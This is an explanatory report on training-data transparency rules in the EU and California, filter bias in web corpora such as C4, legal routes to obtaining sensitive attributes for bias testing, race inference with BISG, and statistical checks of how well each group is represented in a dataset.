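Models are no better documented. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, which found that only 44.2% of models had a model card.

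These percentages measure whether a section has text in it, not whether the text is true, which outsiders can seldom check. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that nobody can query a model to learn whether people consented to the use of their data or what its annotators earned. They compare this with food labels, which are much easier to test. When the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. A company buying a dataset could reduce the risk of relying on a false card by asking the seller for a random sample of records and the original annotation guidelines, and comparing both with the card.

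### Text gathered from the web

The sample record describes 8,200 people who all applied to one company. Language models learn from far larger datasets. FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, contains up to 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, according to Hohensinner and colleagues. No one can establish who wrote each page, under what conditions and with what consent.

Even a list limited to copyrighted works would be hard to compile. In June 2026, Techdirt published an argument by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, against AB 412, a California bill that would require developers to identify copyrighted works in their training data. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of protected works, and information on web pages is often incomplete or impossible to verify. Authors' ethnicity or age would be even harder to establish.

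A developer can record how it built the collection as a whole: which crawls it used and when, which sites supplied the most text, which rules removed pages, and how much each rule removed. Crawl dates matter more than they used to because many site owners now restrict AI crawlers. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative found that within about a year, restrictions had closed off at least 28% of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used web collection. A model trained on later crawls that respect those restrictions may learn less from such sites and more from sites that remain open.

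The filtering rules are especially important to record, because developers discard much of what they crawl. Held describes two methods in the Stanford lecture *Data, Data, and Data*. C4's creators wrote rules by hand and dropped any page or passage that failed one. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary web pages from text the company considered high quality, then kept the web pages that the classifier mistook for high-quality text. Either method can remove more text by or about some groups than others, even though neither uses an author's race or sexuality.

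In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues measured how one of C4's filters affected pages in different dialects of English. The filter removes every page that contains any word on a list of obscene or otherwise "bad" words. They ran it again, kept the pages it removed, and estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model. The filter had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English.

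It was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations such as gay or lesbian. Some of those pages were pornographic, and the list was meant to remove them. But when the researchers read a sample of the removed pages, 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither sexual nor offensive.

The exact dialect figures are uncertain because the statistical model behind them learned from tweets, which are written differently from web pages, but that difference does not easily explain a gap as large as 42% versus 6%. Classifiers can have similar effects. Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, built a filter like GPT-3's and ran it on articles from American school newspapers. It favoured articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas.

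Both groups of researchers could do this work because the developers had described their filters in enough detail for others to reproduce them. Developers of most commercial models now disclose much less. In *Training Data Transparency in AI*, Hugging Face observes that journalists and scholars study the datasets of more open developers instead, as when The Washington Post analysed C4 in place of the data behind ChatGPT.

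### The public summaries

Two recent laws require developers to publish information about this data. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, which others can build on for many different tasks, to publish a summary of their training content. Providers have until August 2027 to do so for models that were already on the market when the requirement took effect. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides the summary into three parts. The first identifies the model and gives the size of each type of data, such as text or images, as one of three very broad ranges. The second lists the sources, including large public datasets, web crawls, user data and synthetic data. The third covers copyright and the removal of illegal content.

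For crawled data, providers must describe their crawlers, the period of collection and the kinds of sites they scraped. They must also list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken, or for smaller companies the top 5% or the top 1,000. One stated aim of the template is to help companies that build products on a model assess the diversity of its data and protect people from discrimination. But it does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources, so a company could learn that a model's data included Nigerian newspapers without learning whether they supplied one page in a hundred or one in a million.

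California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets under twelve headings, including sources, personal information, licensing and cleaning. The law also applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026).

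Bias was among the reasons for the Californian law. According to Shen and colleagues, the California Labor Federation supported the bill partly because employers might use AI to evaluate staff, and biased training data could affect the results. After industry objections, however, legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowed ranges in place of exact counts. The law names no agency to enforce it, but the state's attorney general could probably act under a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. In the EU, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

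The first Californian disclosures were brief. OpenAI listed broad categories, such as publicly available data, data from partners and data from users. Google posted one short statement for services ranging from advertising to YouTube, although it acknowledged that some datasets contain personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three disclosures is detailed enough to change how developers handle data.

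Compliance in Europe began slowly. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four summaries and a Microsoft document with a similar structure but a different title. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker based on Blankvoort and colleagues' method, listed 80 summaries, including several from each of those six companies. The Lab had found none for another 46 models that it thought should have one.

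The method scores each summary on 242 questions. Each answer earns full, half or no marks, and the important questions carry more weight. The transparency grade covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while the usefulness grade covers how easily people can find and understand the information. Of the 64 summaries graded so far, 11 got an A or B for usefulness and 27 got a D or F. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+. The best grades went mostly to smaller developers such as Pleias and to public projects such as Switzerland's Apertus.

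A high grade means that a provider filled in the form well, but a well-completed form may still disclose little. The image-generation company Bria scored 95% for usefulness in January with a model trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. At the low end, Microsoft answered a question about data sources in its Phi-4 document by stating that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

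SpeakLeash, which makes the Polish model Bielik, received middling marks but provided the entry most useful for a bias test. It used an optional field to explain that its data focused on Polish and EU law and administration, and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. A tester could use this to decide which speakers to try the model with first.

### Are lists of contents enough?

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that more detailed lists of a dataset's contents would still not bring accountability, because they would not explain why the data was included. Developers don't disclose how their crawlers choose which pages to collect, or how they judge whether licensed and labelled data is suitable. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Orr thinks these decisions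 determine whose data a model learns from, and that outsiders cannot contest them without knowing about them.

The objection also applies to datasheets. Orr writes that people build datasets by trial and error, and that the documentation then presents the process as a tidy sequence in which each step looks inevitable. Orr had earlier interviewed dataset creators with Kate Crawford for *The social construction of datasets* (2024). Writing the record as the work proceeds, and including the options the team rejected, would partly address this. In the retail example, it would be more useful to know that someone had proposed typing up the paper applications, and that a manager had refused because of the cost, than to know only that the file covers online applicants.

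The audit of C4 supports Orr on filtering. C4's word list removed African American English at nearly seven times the rate of White-aligned English, and a complete list of the sites in C4 would not have revealed this. The European template also omits such decisions by design, since the Commission's notice protects as confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". AB 2013 does include cleaning among its twelve headings, but it requires only a "high-level summary", which need not contain much.

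Supporters of the mandates reply that without them, the public would get less information rather than better information. Developers had been disclosing less over time. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* notes that OpenAI published the composition of GPT-3's training data but released nothing comparable for GPT-4. When sources are public, people can trace the data and examine how it may affect a model. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* defends the Californian law as ordinary consumer protection, comparable to rules requiring companies to disclose what is in breakfast cereal. xAI is challenging that law as forced speech and a threat to its trade secrets. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to temporarily block the law and that xAI's appeal was still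 undecided in late November.

The number of European summaries rose from a handful to 80 within a year, which is good evidence that a mandate backed by fines can make companies publish, although companies also released many new models in that time. The increase does not show that the summaries help anyone find bias. Shen and colleagues argue that an auditor needs the whole dataset or a large random sample of it to judge whether the data represents a population, and neither law gives the public that. They add that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair model, because a developer can give more weight to under-represented groups during training.

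A small addition to both laws would meet much of Orr's objection. For each major filter, developers could report the share of text it removed by language, dialect and topic. Dodge and colleagues produced such figures for C4 as outsiders. A developer that has the discarded pages could produce them more easily, and would not have to publish the filter.

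## Obtaining the sensitive attributes that bias tests need

Lenders and employers hold an applicant's name, address and income, but usually not their ethnicity, religion or disability. Nobody can calculate group fairness measures without knowing, or at least estimating, who belongs to which group. C4's auditors had a similar gap in their data and had to estimate each page's dialect.

In the EU, this gap is partly deliberate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally prohibits organisations from processing special-category data, which includes ethnicity, religion, health, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a lender can usually compare men with women using data it already has. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) points out that discrimination is hard to detect without special-category data, yet the GDPR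 has no specific exemption for bias detection. The AI Act adds an exemption for this purpose.

### What Article 4a permits

Article 4a replaced Article 10(5) of the Act in July 2026. Its first paragraph lets the provider of a high-risk system "exceptionally" process special-category data, to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct the biases that Article 10 requires it to look for. A provider that could find the bias with less sensitive data, or with data on fewer people, must therefore do so. The permission relies on the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest rather than consent, and the rest of the GDPR still applies.

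The provider must also meet six conditions, and *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) stresses that all six apply at once. The table applies them to a bank that builds its own credit-scoring model and wants to know whether it refuses too many good borrowers from ethnic minorities.

| Condition | What the bank could do |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | Try the test with census figures for each neighbourhood first, and keep the results |
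| (b) Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | Store ethnicity under random codes in a separate file that the scoring and marketing systems cannot read |
| (c) Strict, documented access for authorised people only, who must keep the data confidential | Name three analysts, log every time one of them opens the file, and give the modelling team only group totals |
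| (d) No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | Run the test in-house and show an outside auditor the totals |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a deletion date before collecting anything |
| (f) Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do | Add the failed neighbourhood test to the bank's GDPR records |

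The bank's purpose in collecting ethnicity qualifies because the bank is a provider, credit scoring is a high-risk use, and refusing good borrowers from one ethnic group could be unlawful discrimination. Condition (a) is the hardest to meet. District approval rates would not reveal whether the bank treats the groups differently. Suppose it approves 60% of applicants in a district where a tenth of them belong to a minority, and 50% in a district where half do. The second figure is compatible with approving 50% of each group, but also with approving 70% of the majority and 30% of the minority. Synthetic data generated from the bank's records would not help either, because those records do not contain ethnicity and so cannot show how it relates to repayment. An anonymous survey could ask about ethnicity, but the bank could not match the answers to later repayments.

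The bank can therefore probably ask a sample of applicants for their ethnicity, for this test only. It could not rely on Article 4a to keep the answers permanently in customers' files. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) restates the conditions as questions an auditor could ask the bank, such as whether its logs record every access and whether it has a written deletion procedure.

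The bank can rely on Article 4a before its other duties begin, because the article is in a chapter of the Act that already applies. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that they wanted providers to be able to start testing before the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027.

Two of the conditions fit badly with how bias testing works. Condition (e) seems to assume that a provider's work ends once it has found and corrected a bias. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* concludes from it that providers can use the data only during training. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that AI agents, at least, need continuing checks. The Commission's original 2021 proposal covered the "monitoring" of bias as well as its detection and correction, as quoted in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), but Article 4a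 does not include the word. The bank has a related problem because it needs to keep the ethnicity data, like its logs, until it knows who repaid. It could collect and justify a new sample for each later check, though no court has approved that reading of the law.

Condition (d) makes independent testing harder because an auditor who sees only totals cannot check whether the bank assigned people to the right groups. A contractor who works on the bank's instructions may not count as an "other party", since the GDPR distinguishes such contractors from third parties, but Article 4a does not settle the point.

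### The extension to other systems and to deployers

Under the old Article 10(5), only providers of high-risk systems had this permission. The second paragraph of Article 4a extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. A bank that bought its scoring model could now use the permission to test the model on its own customers. A city that scores permit applications, an example given in the recitals, could do the same. The same six conditions apply, and the bias must threaten the same kinds of harm as in Article 10.

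The paragraph ends by stating that it "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. The city may collect data on applicants' religion to test its permit system, but Article 4a does not require it to run any test. Only providers of high-risk systems have that duty.

The European Commission proposed the extension in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), arguing that systems outside the high-risk list can discriminate too. The Commission also wanted to make it easier for companies to comply with data protection law. Its draft required the processing to be "necessary" rather than "strictly necessary".

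The data protection authorities broadly agreed with the aim. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) accepts that a list of high-risk systems can never be exhaustive and that uncorrected bias may put more people at risk than the testing does. But the authorities wanted to limit the permission for other systems to cases where the possible harm was serious enough to justify it. They asked legislators to restore the strict necessity requirement, give examples, and clarify whether the extension created a duty.

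They got most of what they asked for. The final text requires strict necessity throughout, gives permits and licences as an example, and says that it creates no new duty. It names the kinds of harm that justify processing, but does not say how serious the harm must be.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, criticised the extension in a joint position with Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and others. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that the extension will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. EDRi considers pseudonymisation, one of the listed safeguards, weak protection for detailed records, because AI tools can increasingly be used to work out whom they describe. It also sees a gap in oversight, since systems outside the high-risk list are exempt from most of the Act's other requirements. A separate proposal, the Data Omnibus, could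 further loosen the rules on sensitive data in AI development.

The European Disability Forum (EDF) represents people whom biased systems often harm. It wants providers to find and correct that bias, but objects to how they could use sensitive data to do so. Information about a disability usually counts as health data, and EDF's *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* warns that organisations could use it without consent and would largely judge for themselves how much they need. EDF also fears that companies could profit from data that disabled people had no choice about supplying, since recordings of sign language or atypical speech are commercially valuable.

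The lack of consent matters most where an organisation already holds the data, as a hospital or a benefits office does. A bank that has never recorded ethnicity has to ask for it, and people can decline to answer. EDRi's worry about oversight seems somewhat overstated, because the national data protection authorities supervise all processing under Article 4a, whatever the system's risk class, although they may not have the staff to check it. EDF's objection that the permission is broad but the duty is narrow is harder to answer. An organisation can collect the data, find a disparity and do nothing about it without breaching Article 4a, although discrimination law may still require it to act.

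In mid-2026, the Commission and the EDPB were still writing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, which will cover bias detection. The final version could come by the end of 2026, according to *A view from Brussels* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### Asking people directly

Researchers normally judge the other methods against self-report, because people know their own ethnicity better than an algorithm does. The main weakness of self-report is that some people do not answer, and they may differ from those who do. Suppose 1,000 people from a minority apply for loans and the bank approves 400. If the bank asks for their ethnicity after the decision, 60% of the approved applicants might answer but only 30% of the refused ones. The bank would then count 240 approvals among 420 answers and calculate an approval rate of 57% instead of 40%.

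Asking every applicant before the decision avoids most of this error. The bank can also check whether applicants who left the question blank were approved at a different rate from those who answered. It should explain that the answer will not affect the decision, since applicants have good reason to suspect that it might.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

American regulators and lenders often infer race instead. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live. For a person with surname *s* in area *g*, the probability of belonging to group *r* is

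P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all groups *r′*. For example, suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant lives in an area that is home to 20 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 5 of every 100,000 white Americans. The two products are in the ratio 0.4 × 20 = 8 to 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 8/11, or 73%.

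An analyst then has to turn these probabilities into approval rates. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, explain how the common methods go wrong. One method assigns people to a group if their probability of belonging to it reaches a threshold, such as 80%, and drops everyone else. This can make a disparity look larger or smaller, depending on the threshold. Another uses the probabilities as weights, so that the applicant above counts as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one. If she is Black and the lender refuses her, 27% of that refusal is counted in the white group's figures, which makes the gap look smaller.

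The errors can be large. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) found that BISG understated the racial gap in small-business loan approvals by 43%. Fisher and colleagues restate the result as a gap of 1.4 percentage points with BISG and 2.3 points with the benchmark, which was itself an estimate of race from images.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) had a better benchmark in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, because voters in North Carolina report their own race when they register. They assigned each of 1.85 million voters the average car insurance premium for their postcode area, age group and sex, then inferred each voter's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names. This method labelled 65% of the 433,825 Black voters correctly and 140,072 of them, almost a third, as white. The 73.9% accuracy that the paper gives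 for Black voters is the share of people labelled Black who had reported being Black.

The next table shows how much more each group paid than white voters, in dollars a month. The middle column shows the gap that would result if mislabelling only mixed members of different groups together.

| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
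| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

The measured premium gap for Black voters was 29% too large, even though misclassification by itself shrinks gaps, because white people wrongly placed in a minority group pull its average towards their own. The method tends to label Black people in mostly white areas as white, and white people in mostly Black areas as Black. Premiums were higher in areas with more Black residents, so the people labelled Black were concentrated in areas with high premiums. The gap remained too large after the researchers controlled for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment.

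This dataset probably exaggerates the effect, since a voter's address influences both the inferred race and the premium, whereas a loan decision depends more on personal details. But an auditor who has only inferred race cannot easily tell whether the error makes a disparity look larger or smaller, so multiplying by a standard correction factor would not work.

Better statistical methods can make estimates of disparity more accurate. Fisher and colleagues, two of whom work only for the company Stratyfy, replaced the weighted average with a regression of approvals on the race probabilities. They dropped addresses and used applicants' incomes to improve the starting probabilities. In a partly simulated test on mortgage data from Los Angeles, these changes cut the typical error in the Black–white impact ratio from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. An error of 10.6 points could move a ratio of 0.75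 to 0.86, across the four-fifths threshold. The method assumes that surnames are unrelated to approval among people of the same race. This assumption would fail if, for example, some surnames were more common in richer families. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) found that BISG's estimates of mortgage approval rates were especially poor for Black and Hispanic applicants, and improved them by adding details such as income and loan amount.

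BISG also leaves some people without a label. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, it could not assign a race or ethnicity to 12,744 of 125,345 applicants, about one in ten.

Inference is less useful in Europe, where most countries lack comparable tables of surnames by ethnicity. Inferring ethnicity also does not avoid the GDPR, because a label of "probably Roma" is itself information about ethnic origin. A European bank that infers ethnicity would still need Article 4a or another exception, and would get worse data than if it had asked people directly.

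### Synthetic data and trusted third parties

Synthetic data is more useful to an organisation that already holds sensitive attributes. A hospital could generate artificial patient records that preserve the relation between ethnicity and diagnosis, and let developers test on them. However, EDF notes that artificial records can repeat the gaps and biases of the real ones. If a group has 30 real patients, generating 3,000 artificial ones from their records adds no information about the group.

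A trusted third party can keep the sensitive attributes away from the organisation under test. A lender, for example, sends coded decisions to the third party, which matches them with its own ethnicity data and returns only the rates for each group. Xin and colleagues recommend considering this approach for insurers and cite British government work on such intermediaries. The results depend on how well the two files match. If the third party has no record of recent migrants, for instance, the test will omit them.

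In the EU, such an intermediary would need its own legal basis. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* pointed out in 2021 that the draft exemption gave data brokers no way to collect sensitive data for providers. Article 4a covers more organisations, but they must still be providers or deployers, and condition (d) stops them from passing the data on. A third party could instead ask people for explicit consent, but this brings back the problem of non-response. A European lender's best option is probably to ask a sample of applicants to disclose their sensitive attributes voluntarily, before it decides on their applications.

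### Using race to correct a model in the United States

Once American lenders have measured a disparity, the law limits how they can correct it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits treating applicants differently because of their race, a practice called disparate treatment. In the earlier lending example, the model approved 80% of the good risks in group A but only 60% in group B. The simplest correction would be a lower cut-off score for group B, but two applicants with the same score could then get different decisions because of their race, which the Act forbids.

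Lenders therefore try to keep race out of the decision and use it only in testing. A lender can train many models without race as an input, use inferred race to compare their disparities, and pick one that predicts repayment about as well as the original model but with smaller disparities. Lawyers call this a search for less discriminatory algorithms. The chosen model treats applicants with the same details alike, although race influenced which model the lender chose.

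It is less clear how far lenders may go in this direction. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, noted that regulators had not yet issued guidance on whether credit models should use techniques from fairness research at all. Similarly, in Europe, Article 4a lets a bank process ethnicity to correct a bias but does not authorise a separate cut-off for each ethnic group, which could itself be unlawful discrimination.

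*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews with people across the field, found that lenders do a minimum of testing that is largely absent in other industries, but their methods vary widely. They test mainly because supervisors examine them. If the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau goes ahead with its plan to drop disparate impact from Regulation B, many lenders may see less reason to estimate their applicants' race.

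## Measuring how well each group is represented

An organisation that knows its applicants' sensitive attributes, or can estimate them, can check whether its data represents each group well enough. The check has five steps:

1. Choose a reference population, meaning the people the data ought to represent.
2. Define the groups, including the intersectional ones.
3. Count the records in each group, and how many of them have each label.
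4. Compare the results with the reference population.
5. Decide which gaps are large enough to matter.

A computer can do the counting, but the other steps need judgement.

### Choosing the reference population

*Data Quality Assessment* (2024) points out that nobody can assess how representative a dataset is without first defining a reference to compare it with. The choice of reference can change whether a group appears overrepresented or underrepresented. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which heart-failure patients will have to return within a month of going home, and 30% of the patients in its training data are over 75. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

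| Reference population | Share over 75 | Share in the data divided by share in the reference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of the city | 8% | 3.75 | Far too many older people |
| Patients referred to the heart clinic | 30% | 1.00 | A perfect match |
| Patients admitted with heart failure | 60% | 0.50 | Half as many older people as there should be |

The last row is the relevant one because it describes the patients the hospital will use the model on. Summary statistics are often enough for the comparison. Here a count of admissions by age would do, so the hospital doesn't need individual patient records.

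Training data should sometimes be compared with a wider population than the people a system will serve. Say a minority makes up 20% of the adults in a lender's region, 10% of its applicants and 10% of its training data. The data match the applicants, who are the people the model will score. But if members of the minority don't apply because they expect to be refused, a comparison with applicants alone won't reveal that they are missing. A lender that wants their business should also compare its data with the region's adult population.

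### Searching for groups with too few records

Matching the reference population isn't enough for very small groups, as the earlier example of Native Americans showed. A dataset also needs coverage, which means enough records of every group for a model to learn from. Coverage is easy to check for one attribute, but the number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) presents a way to search these combinations.

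A pattern is any combination of attribute values, such as "Hispanic" or "Hispanic and widowed". Its coverage is the number of records that match it, and it is uncovered if its coverage is below a threshold the user chooses. One test used COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants published by the news organisation ProPublica, with 6,889 people and four attributes: sex (two values), age (four), race (four) and marital status (seven). A pattern can also leave any attribute unspecified, which adds one option to each, so there are 3 × 5 × 5 × 8 = 600 patterns.

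The search doesn't have to check them all, because adding a condition to a pattern can't add records. If there are too few widowed Hispanics, there must also be too few widowed Hispanic women. One version of the search therefore starts with the broadest patterns, adds one condition at a time, and stops extending any pattern that is uncovered. It reports only the maximal uncovered patterns, which become covered if any one of their conditions is dropped, so the analyst sees "widowed Hispanics" but not every smaller group within it.

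Each attribute value in COMPAS, taken alone, met a threshold of 10, but the search still found 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which combined only two attributes. For example, the data included only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had reoffended several times. Someone who knows the field must then review the list, because some combinations, such as teenagers with graduate degrees, are also rare in reality. The number of patterns grows exponentially in the worst case, but the search took less than 100 seconds on up to a million Airbnb listings with 15 attributes.

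Asudeh and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of about 30 records per group, and ran an experiment that seems to support it. They trained models to predict whether defendants had reoffended, which they inferred from the number of previous offences. The training data included 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 Hispanic women, and they tested each model on 20 others. With none in the training data, the model was right about fewer than half of the 20. Accuracy for Hispanic women improved as more were added, and the improvement slowed at around 40. Overall accuracy was 76% in every case, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

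The test included only 20 people, though, so each person accounts for five percentage points and the exact shape of that curve is unreliable. The right threshold probably also depends on how much a group resembles the others. Models trained without any women of "other" races were correct for 39% of those women, while models trained without any men of "other" races were correct for 59% of those men.

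### Why small groups defeat testing

Thirty records may help a model learn about a group, but they are too few to test it on. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 10 of the 40 good borrowers in a group, an error rate of 25%. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for a rate *p* measured on *n* records is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 40) = 0.25 ± 0.13.

The smaller group's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 38%. If the largest group's rate is 15%, the test cannot show whether the model is less accurate for the smaller group.

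| Records | 95% interval around a measured rate of 25% |
|---|---|
| 40 | 12% to 38% |
| 100 | 17% to 33% |
| 300 | 20% to 30% |
| 1,000 | 22% to 28% |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many records. Only records that enter the calculation count toward that number, and recall is calculated only from people who would repay. In group B of the earlier lending example, 30% of applicants would repay, so the lender would need about 1,000 applicants from that group to get 300 usable records.

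The formula is unreliable when the observed error rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model makes no errors on 40 records, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the true error rate is certainly zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0% to about 9% in that case.

This uncertainty carries over to the impact ratio. If a lender approves 10 of 40 applicants from a small group and 40% of a very large one, the ratio is 0.63. Given the uncertainty in the small group's rate alone, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.96, a range that includes the four-fifths threshold. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) therefore proposes a confidence interval around the ratio. Testing many groups also creates a risk of false alarms. An analyst who checks 60 groups that the model treats identically should expect about three to look different at the 95% level.

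Before collecting test data, a lender should decide the smallest disparity it needs to detect and calculate how many records that requires. For a group of 40, a finding of "no significant disparity" is very weak evidence that none exists.

### Uniform Bias

A dataset may hold plenty of records from a group and still record few of its members as successful. Scarone (2026), in *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle*, uses a measure for this called Uniform Bias:

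b = 1 − f(s,y) / f(y),

where f(s,y) is the share of group *s* with label *y*, and f(y) is the share of the whole dataset with that label. If *b* is 0, the group has the label exactly as often as everyone together. If *b* is 0.2, it has the label 20% less often, and a negative value means that it has the label more often. Scarone, Viola and colleagues, in *A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation*, give the example of a company that hires 200 of 600 applicants, or one in three. At that rate it would hire 50 of the 150 women who applied. It hires 40, so *b* for women is 0.2.

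They also apply it to Adult, a set of US census records that is a poor benchmark but a convenient example. The label is whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In a version with 32,561 records, 24.1% of people have the high-income label but only 10.9% of women do, so *b* for women is 1 − 10.9/24.1 = 0.55. In the full dataset of 48,842 records, Scarone reports a *b* of 0.70 for non-white women, which means that about 7% of them have the label, compared with about 24% of everyone. Checking sex alone would miss this larger gap.

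The impact ratio compares two groups on a yes-or-no outcome. Uniform Bias gives every group, including intersectional groups, its own figure without needing a comparison group. It also works for labels with several values, such as low, medium and high risk.

Scarone and colleagues claim that Uniform Bias (*b*) has a further advantage over the impact ratio. They construct datasets of 1,000 people in which 20% of a disadvantaged group succeed and 80% of everyone else do. The impact ratio is always 0.25, but *b* for the disadvantaged group falls from 0.75 when it has 5 members to 0.015 when it has 995. They argue that the impact ratio doesn't reflect an important difference between these datasets. But the fall to 0.015 looks more like a fault in Uniform Bias. The gap in success rates is still four to one, and *b* is tiny only because the group is compared with the average for the whole dataset,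 of which it makes up nearly all. A *b* of 0.015 would pass the tolerance of 0.1 that they suggest as an example. The five privileged people have a *b* of −2.94, so an analyst who calculates it for every group would still notice the gap. It seems safest to report both measures.

*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) advises against ratios altogether because they can suggest severe discrimination when groups are very unequal in size or positive outcomes are rare. The same caution applies to Uniform Bias, which is based on a ratio.

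Finally, *b* does not depend on the number of records, so it cannot replace a coverage check. Scarone used a program to shrink a credit-card dataset as far as it could while keeping the groups' label rates close. The program left as few as 24 records, and the accuracy of models trained on them fell sharply.

### When equal rates are the wrong target

Like demographic parity, a target of *b* = 0 assumes the groups do not differ. The target is defensible when the label records a decision and there is no reason to think the groups differ in the factors that should determine it. In the hiring example, it is reasonable if the women who applied were as well qualified as the men.

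Equalising the rates is harder to defend when the label records a fact. Women in the Adult data have the high-income label less often largely because they earned less, so the 0.55 mostly reflects an unequal labour market rather than a fault in the records. Scarone imagines a property company that uses Adult to train a model for screening tenants. Equalising the rates might stop that model from treating sex as a sign of income, but it would not make any woman better able to afford the rent.

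In medicine, making rates equal across groups can be dangerous. Suppose a disease affects 2% of people under 50 and 20% of people over 70, and a dataset has 1,000 people from each group. The overall rate is 11%, so *b* is 0.82 for the younger group and −0.82 for the older one. If a hospital adjusted the data so that both groups had a rate of 11%, its model would learn to overestimate the risk for younger patients and miss disease in older ones.

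Scarone's framework allows for this with an adjustable target ratio, K, for each group and label. The data count as unbiased if f(s,y)/f(y) = K. Setting every K to 1 gives the original rule. In the disease example, an expert would set K to 0.18 for the younger group and 1.82 for the older one.

This works only if the expert has a sound basis for K. If K comes from the dataset's own rates, any gap already in the dataset will be treated as correct. A disease register may contain the same diagnostic bias as the labels, so a study that tested everyone would be a better source. Scarone and colleagues faced this difficulty with COMPAS, where women received high-risk scores 30% less often than defendants overall. They leave it to experts to decide whether that reflects a real difference or discrimination.

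A target relative to the dataset's average can also hide missing cases. If the hospital recorded the disease in only 12% of its older patients instead of 20%, the overall rate would fall to 7%, and the older group's ratio to it would fall only from 1.82 to 1.71. Comparing 12% with 20% directly is clearer when an outside rate is available.

### Standard measures, and whether they predict fairer models

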